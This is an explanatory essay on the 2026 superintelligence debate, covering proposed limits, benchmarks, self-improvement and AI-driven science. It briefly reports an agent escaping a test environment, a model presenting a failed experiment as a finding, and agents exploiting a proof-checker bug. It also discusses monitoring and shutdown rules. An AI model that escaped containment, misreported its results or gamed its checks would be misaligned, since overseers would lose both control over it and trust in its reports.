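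*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape control. Soares signed it, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who is known for campaigning for faster AI progress. The signatories distrust Anthropic for different reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for a ban.

### What delay would cost

The companies' second reply is that superintelligence would do too much good to give up. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Altman and Brockman think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

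The strength of this reply depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, as well as on the size of the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, if superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 million deaths on average, or as many as about 27 years of delay. If waiting removed the whole risk, it would be worth waiting up to 27 years. If it only reduced the risk from 10 percent to 9, anything over three years would be too long. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for waiting.

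Aguirre doubts that the choice is so stark. He thinks "Tool AI", powerful systems under human control, could advance medicine and science without superintelligence. His proposal resembles Suleyman's hope for specialised systems and has the same problem, because the virtual biologist Amodei has in mind comes close to having the combination of properties that Aguirre would forbid.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

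In their most detailed replies, the companies accept that the danger is real and propose to approach superintelligence in steps. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which cites keeping people in control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Constantin reports that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it. They propose that AI companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and loosen it as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing.

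OpenAI wants to use perplexity, among other tests, to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) explains that he published OpenAI's own scores, although they would help competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

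Perplexity is a reasonable measure of progress in the first stage of training, but a poor measure of danger. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from models that reason at length before they answer. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, since language models already predict text better than people do.

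OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Its best evidence of good faith is that it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### Pacing the frontier

Two months before Amodei's first essay on the subject, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is built. The employees asked for the means to slow down, but did not say how fast is too fast or who would decide.

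Amodei goes further. He used to think a slowdown made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically in the summer of 2026. In September he proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators.

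In November he also outlined legislation. Its most original element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. It is also delaying the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

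Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate what these measures would achieve. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he assumes that companies apply the waiting periods to each improvement from now on.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, proposed for law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
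| 14 days' wait, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week training delay at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | – |

Even the longest of these delays is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, though he would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably essential, and complains that Amodei's second essay gives it little attention. Amodei would also let the government block models that pose an "unacceptable risk", but Lifland sees no way to avoid disputes over which risks are unacceptable while the science of measuring risk is so poor.

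Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows every company may benefit the one in the lead. That is a good reason not to let the industry write the rules alone, but it doesn't make the rules bad, and Amodei does want governments to enforce them.

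Microsoft's approach is to regulate how its models behave. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the company's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such rules do not limit capability, and they work only if training can make a model follow them, which the critics doubt.

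In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information. In one, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. That would stop the race without a treaty, but everyone else would have to trust that company, and it would still have to control its own superintelligence.

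## Are AI systems on course to surpass people at everything?

The companies building superintelligence and the campaigners who want to ban it mostly agree that AI will keep improving until it surpasses people. The companies' case depends on this premise and on a second one, that such a system could run as very many fast copies. Recent test scores make both premises plausible, but AI does much worse at ordinary professional work, especially where nobody can check the result quickly.

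### Test scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because most models take several of the same tests, Epoch can estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first at 169. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, and Epoch soon reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

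A gain of five points in about two months is roughly twice the earlier pace, but it is too little evidence to show that progress is speeding up. Scores on the index also change after a model's release. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October the scores were 169 and 166, presumably because results from more tests had come in. The index compares models only with one another, so no score marks human-level performance.

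ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, allows a comparison between people and AI models. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In September OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent. The software company MindStudio pointed out that OpenAI had used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and had compared its score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

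By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one, according to ARC Prize. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard set-up. The adapted set-up is reasonable for judging a finished product, which may well keep its reasoning between steps, but the standard one is fairer for measuring progress. Even in the standard set-up, the best models' scores rose from almost zero to more than two thirds in eight months. ARC Prize has cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

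The rise was almost as steep on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier opened in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to separate the best models. AI systems have since proved important open conjectures, so their skill in mathematics extends beyond test questions.

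### Real work

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at GPT-6 Astra's launch that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. Two months later, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, more cautiously called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' jobs, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Even so, Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

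The mistakes were often mistakes of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer in, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis. In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

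Other tests of paid or professional work also show large gaps:

- The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a project as automated if the AI's is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects at the index's release, and Fable 5 later managed 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with two newer versions.
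- Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. Every agent tested, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier, as The College Fix reported.
- GDPx has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it but is bad at software engineering, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out industries such as government and real estate, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can do everything.

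The length of a task matters too, even when success is easy to check. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game that requires a long series of decisions, and the computer records whether the player wins. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20 percent of games, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent, according to Mantell and Stewart.

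### Is the gap closing?

The way companies train models probably explains part of the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones. A program can check millions of attempts at a proof or a piece of code and reward those that succeed. Nobody can grade research plans as easily on that scale, and it may take months to learn whether a plan was any good.

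AI has improved at open-ended work. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. By October the leading models were meeting about two thirds of Epoch's criteria, and Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen about sixfold.

That is progress, but it does not show that the gap is closing. Scores on FrontierMath cannot exceed 100 percent, so the test stops measuring improvement as models near that limit, and the gap can appear to shrink when it hasn't. Epoch's test has the opposite bias, because Epoch removed the task of making basic charts after Fable 5.1 learned to do it, leaving only tasks that models still fail. On balance, AI is improving at both kinds of work, but the evidence is too weak to say at which it is improving faster. Anyone who claims that AI will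 soon surpass people at everything still has to explain how models will learn good judgment in areas where their work is hard to grade.

### DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. All four could happen at once, and progress on one could help the others.

- **Scaling.** Companies could keep adding computing power and data. In chess, for example, a program that looks at more positions plays better. But the number of possible games grows so fast that brute force fails even there, and the best programs depend on knowing which moves are worth examining.
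- **New methods.** There is fairly broad agreement that today's basic recipe, in which a model learns mostly from human writing and then stops learning, will not produce AGI. Researchers are working on longer memory and on models that keep learning. A completely different kind of system might use far less data or energy, but nobody can forecast when one will appear.
- **Groups of agents.** Many AI systems could work together as a company or a market. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee at once, and would need fewer layers of management.
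- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI could speed up the research that produces better AI.

The third pathway is to have many AI systems work together. If individual models stopped improving at about human level but computing power kept growing, companies could run millions of them, and the group might outperform any human organisation. But today's groups of agents gain mostly by doing many things in parallel, and often consist of copies of one model. Human teams also gain from having members who know different things, and it is unclear how much copies could gain in this way.

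### How fast computing power grows

The crucial quantity for scaling is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Better algorithms have made a given amount of computing power go about three times as far each year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 because all three figures are uncertain.

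If the number of AI copies that companies can run grows tenfold each year, it will grow a thousandfold in three years. In ten years, companies could run ten billion copies for every copy of today's models, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

Spending is the least sustainable of the three trends. Alphabet alone expected capital spending of about $180 billion in 2026. If that grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach about $110 trillion in seven years, roughly the size of today's world economy. But even if spending stopped growing, the other two trends would make AI cheaper very quickly. Genewein and colleagues assume that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of four each year, so that a job costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

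This is good evidence for the part of premise 2 about large numbers of copies. It is weaker evidence for premise 1, because nobody knows how much each increase in effective compute will improve ability. If each equal step in ability took ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth in compute each year would bring one step a year. If ability grew in proportion to effective compute, it would also grow tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues say there is no definite answer, and that the truth may lie anywhere between these two cases.

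### What could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues also list seven obstacles and possible ways around them. They do not claim to know which, if any, would stop progress.

| Obstacle | Why it might slow AI | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Models may use up high-quality human text this decade | Simulations, and data that models generate themselves |
| Cost and resources | Money, chips, energy and land may not keep up | Income from AI, and greater efficiency |
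| Limits of neural networks | Today's approach may never reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | Very large numbers of AI researchers |
| The abstraction barrier | Models learn from human concepts and may be unable to form new ones | Learning directly from experiments and the physical world |
| The evaluation problem | People may be unable to judge work that is better than their own | Tests that AI helps to create and grade |
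| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or new laws may stop companies | Competition between companies and countries would push the other way |

A thought experiment illustrates the abstraction barrier. In it, a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Even if a model did produce the right concept, someone would still have to test it with experiments, which take time.

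The evaluation problem already appears in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. In an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, researchers asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents then warned the rest, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. AI may get better only at such tricks if companies cannot tell them from good work.

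### How AI could speed up its own progress

Recursive self-improvement could begin well before AI can work without human help. An AI system can write better code or design better chips for its successor. It can also produce proofs, tools and worked solutions that later models learn from, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games. Agents can also specialise and use the time this saves to do more research.

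A simple equation shows how different the results could be:

dA/dt = A^r

Here A is AI's ability to do AI research, with its present level set at 1, and dA/dt is how fast that ability grows. The exponent r measures how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvement, after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find. Each time A doubles, its speed of growth is multiplied by 2^r. One unit of time is how long A would take to double if it kept growing at its starting speed.

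| Time | A when r = 0.5 | A when r = 1 | A when r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | No finite value |

When r is 0.5, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into two units of time. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the use of the word "singularity" for an extremely rapid take-off in AI comes from it.

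No real system can grow without limit, so the equation must stop applying before time 2. But the limit might be very high. With r at 1.5, A would reach 100 after 1.8 units of time, and even if growth slowed after that, AI would still be 100 times better than at the start.

Measuring r is difficult, partly because the three curves are so similar at first. At time 0.5, the fastest is only about 14 percent ahead of the slowest, well within the error of most measurements of AI progress. Companies are also adding chips and staff, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from AI. And r could fall if one of the obstacles in DeepMind's list began to slow progress.

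Another difficulty is that ability, A, has no natural unit. Suppose one researcher measures it by effective compute and sees it grow tenfold every year, which suggests that r is 1. Another researcher, studying the same machines, counts each tenfold increase as one point and sees a steady gain of one point a year, which suggests that r is 0. Calling progress "exponential" therefore means little without saying what is growing.

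### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses this term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under people's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

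More detailed figures followed on 18 November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarised them:

| Length of the task for a person | Completed without human help in March | Completed without human help in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

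Success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. But OpenAI's researchers also changed what they asked agents to do, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better. The task lengths are also estimates. These figures help in interpreting the September announcement, because a system that completes some tasks lasting several days may still fail most tasks that take a single working day.

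Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Since people can test code, the lower figure is some evidence against the idea that AI fails mainly where results are hard to check. But large software systems may have so many connected parts that testing one part shows little about whether the whole system works.

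OpenAI already uses agents on a large scale. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that its agents did about three days' work for every day its researchers worked. By October the figure was 5.7 eight-hour days of agent running time per researcher per day. The median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest users spent up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These numbers show how much OpenAI relies on agents, but an agent can run for a long time and produce nothing useful.

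OpenAI's researchers still value agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would in theory give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". In the sample of ideas that the company examined, people came up with those behind GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

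Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness.

The best evidence that this activity speeds up progress comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. In November, METR found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But the study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

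If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no other help, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, and the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast. So if METR is right that AI explains most of the increase, Claude probably also helps a good deal with work that people lead. If that work is hard to automate, it will take up more and more of researchers' time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this and computing power as possible limits on research. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of agent activity suggest.

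A 1.9-fold increase in research speed is a large gain, but it isn't enough to determine r. The speed could rise once and stay there, as it might after a company bought better equipment. Recursive self-improvement becomes explosive only if each new generation of AI shortens the time to the next by more than growing difficulty lengthens it.

### Can the acceleration last?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it very unlikely that such growth would continue for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that very fast growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. He thus gives reasons to expect r in the equation to be low or to fall.

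The computer chip is the standard example of research getting harder. Economists have estimated that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and that real growth usually flattens into an S-shaped curve, but argue that AI companies could increase the number of artificial researchers far more quickly than universities can train human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases 18-fold in about 15 months. Their figures imply that the same increase would take about two years without any growth in spending, still far less than the roughly half a century it took for human chip researchers.

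This reply is strong where research consists mainly of thinking, but much weaker where researchers have to run large experiments. There, 18 times as many researchers would compete for the same chips, and new chip factories take years to build. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against the prediction that AI will improve without limit within a few years. It gives less reason to think that AI will stop near human level, because an S-shaped curve can flatten far above that level, and because Genewein and colleagues describe pathways that need no acceleration.

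### What would settle the question

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would make forecasts of slow progress hard to defend: an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

Both thresholds are closer than they were in early 2026. AI has helped to translate Bun, a software tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But a translation is unusually easy to check for a large project, because the original program shows what the new one should do. A product designed from scratch would be a better test. Anthropic's 26 percent is about half of the second threshold, but it counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, which is not fully automated.

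Repeating METR's study would help more than another benchmark. If the study's figure of 1.9 rose with each generation of models while spending on chips grew at its usual rate, that would be evidence for a high r. If it stayed near 2 as models improved, Thorstad's view would be more plausible. METR would need full access to company data, and Anthropic's redactions show that it will not get this by default.

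For open-ended work, Epoch could keep every task in its test, including those models have learned to do, and add new ones that no company has trained for. Researchers could also train a model only on scientific texts written before a major discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself.

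## Would science, medicine and technology speed up as claimed?

AI does best at tasks whose results are quick and easy to check. If the same is true of research, AI should speed up mathematics first and medicine last, because nobody knows whether a drug works until patients have taken it for months or years. The evidence so far fits that order and allows a first test of premise 3 in the companies' case, that a shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding back most fields.

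### The forecasts and their dates

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of what he hopes for, including the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. The 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, so the forecast had no calendar date. But in June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends lasted "only a year or two longer". That would put the forecast's deadline between about 2032 and 2038.

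Hassabis made a similar prediction in April 2025, when he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that an end to disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". In January 2025 he hoped that the first AI-designed drugs from his own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, would be in clinical trials by the end of that year, but a year later he moved the date to the end of 2026.

In June 2025 Altman predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026. This is the easiest of the three forecasts to test, because it requires a new idea rather than a cure. He was much more speculative about 2035, when he thought the world might solve high-energy physics one year and start colonising space the next.

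### Mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then confirms that every step follows from earlier ones.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 research problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them, and most of the results came from a single prompt.

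Only about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to a November post on the Xena Project blog by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. Even a successful check can leave doubts about the accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. The study found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so a reader who trusts the theorem may still learn the wrong reason for it.

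#### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

On 24 November OpenAI released another batch of results, including two on linear programming. Airlines, factories and power companies use linear programming to find the best plan within fixed limits. Suppose a bakery makes bread and cakes and has only so much flour and oven time. On a graph with loaves along one axis and cakes along the other, each limit is a straight line, and the plans the bakery can carry out fill a shape with straight sides. At least one corner of that shape is always a most profitable plan. With three products the shape is a solid with flat faces, and with a thousand it has a thousand dimensions, but the bakery still needs to check only the corners.

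The simplex method, the classic way to find the best corner, moves from corner to corner along the edges, so it needs at least as many steps as there are edges on the shortest route. In 1957 the mathematician Warren Hirsch proposed that the shortest route between any two corners never has more edges than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube, which has six faces and three dimensions, that limit is three edges, the distance between opposite corners.

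In 2010 Francisco Santos constructed a shape that broke Hirsch's limit, but only by about 5 percent. Mathematicians then asked whether some larger polynomial limit, such as the number of faces cubed, always holds. OpenAI's model proved that none does by constructing families of shapes in which the longest of these routes eventually outgrows any polynomial.

The second result is an algorithm for linear programming that mathematicians had sought for decades. Earlier algorithms with a guaranteed speed need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The new one is "strongly polynomial", which means the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

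Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, gives a sense of the pace. He had run open online collaborations on the Hirsch question in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture, another famous problem, in 2015 and 2016. Neither group solved its problem, and OpenAI later released solutions to both on the same day. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the work took or how far people steered it.

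The disproof will change very little for airlines, so AI can solve a central problem in a practical subject without improving practice. Huiberts, a researcher in the field, reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest shape in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. Real software also doesn't move strictly from corner to corner. Among other things, it alters the limits slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that the simplex method is efficient when it does this.

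#### Proofs that nobody has read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November after months of work. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the count of primes below any given number can stray from the estimate given by a known formula. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

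The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it a day later after four checks:

- Experts had already confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
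- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, so a bug in any one of them could not explain the result.

None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Reading that much at 100 pages a day would take about seven years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will also take years. In this part of mathematics, understanding a proof is now the slow step, though AI may be able to speed that up too.

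AI is already speeding up the search for mistakes. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another expert had already spent months on the draft, but readers using AI models found problems and reported them to Vakil in about eight hours.

In early December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed a space that can be matched continuously, but not smoothly (roughly, without creases), with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof-checking software Lean checked one such counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but not the accompanying results about families of counterexamples.

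A second proof from OpenAI relies on tools that people invented. Morrison (2026) writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the proof follows a programme Morrison helped to develop and uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with two colleagues. According to one number theorist, the Riemann proof likewise draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Genewein and colleagues consider inventing basic concepts a possible barrier for AI, and these results don't show that AI can invent its own. But human mathematicians also work mostly with concepts they inherit, and few ever solve a problem this famous, so Altman's forecast for 2026 was correct.

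### Laboratory biology

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. That is about 20,000 hours of agent time, or ten years of full-time work for one person, if an agent does as much in an hour as a person. The agents could work so fast because other biologists had already collected and sequenced the DNA. Learning what the enzymes do requires laboratory tests, and in early October their function was still unknown, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

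Who found the system first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Mestre is right, the agents may have been fast, but they found something people could find without them, and they may have had help.

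Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported in August that some mathematicians wanted to hold OpenAI to the same academic standards as people. OpenAI replied that it was meeting those standards and promised small updates to its paper.

An earlier case shows more clearly that AI speeds up biology by producing hypotheses faster. In February 2025 Google gave its "AI co-scientist" a problem that José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London had studied for years: how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days the system proposed the explanation that the group had confirmed but not yet published. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had received an earlier paper by the group, which contained an important part of the answer. Even without that help, the two days would cover only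 proposing the explanation. Penadés could recognise it as correct only because his group had already done the experiments.

### Materials and energy

A new material takes longer to check than a proof, because somebody has to make it and then find a use for it. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, reported that a system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

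Robots can make materials faster, but someone still has to identify what they have made. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that an automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new, largely because the software had analyzed the X-ray measurements incorrectly. Proof-checking software would have caught a comparable mistake in mathematics at once.

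AI has helped with energy research too. In 2022 DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory used it to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in place inside an experimental fusion reactor. But the abundant energy Altman describes would also require new power stations and transmission lines. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that such lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. It also expected data centres to use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, so Altman's own industry will take a growing share of the supply.

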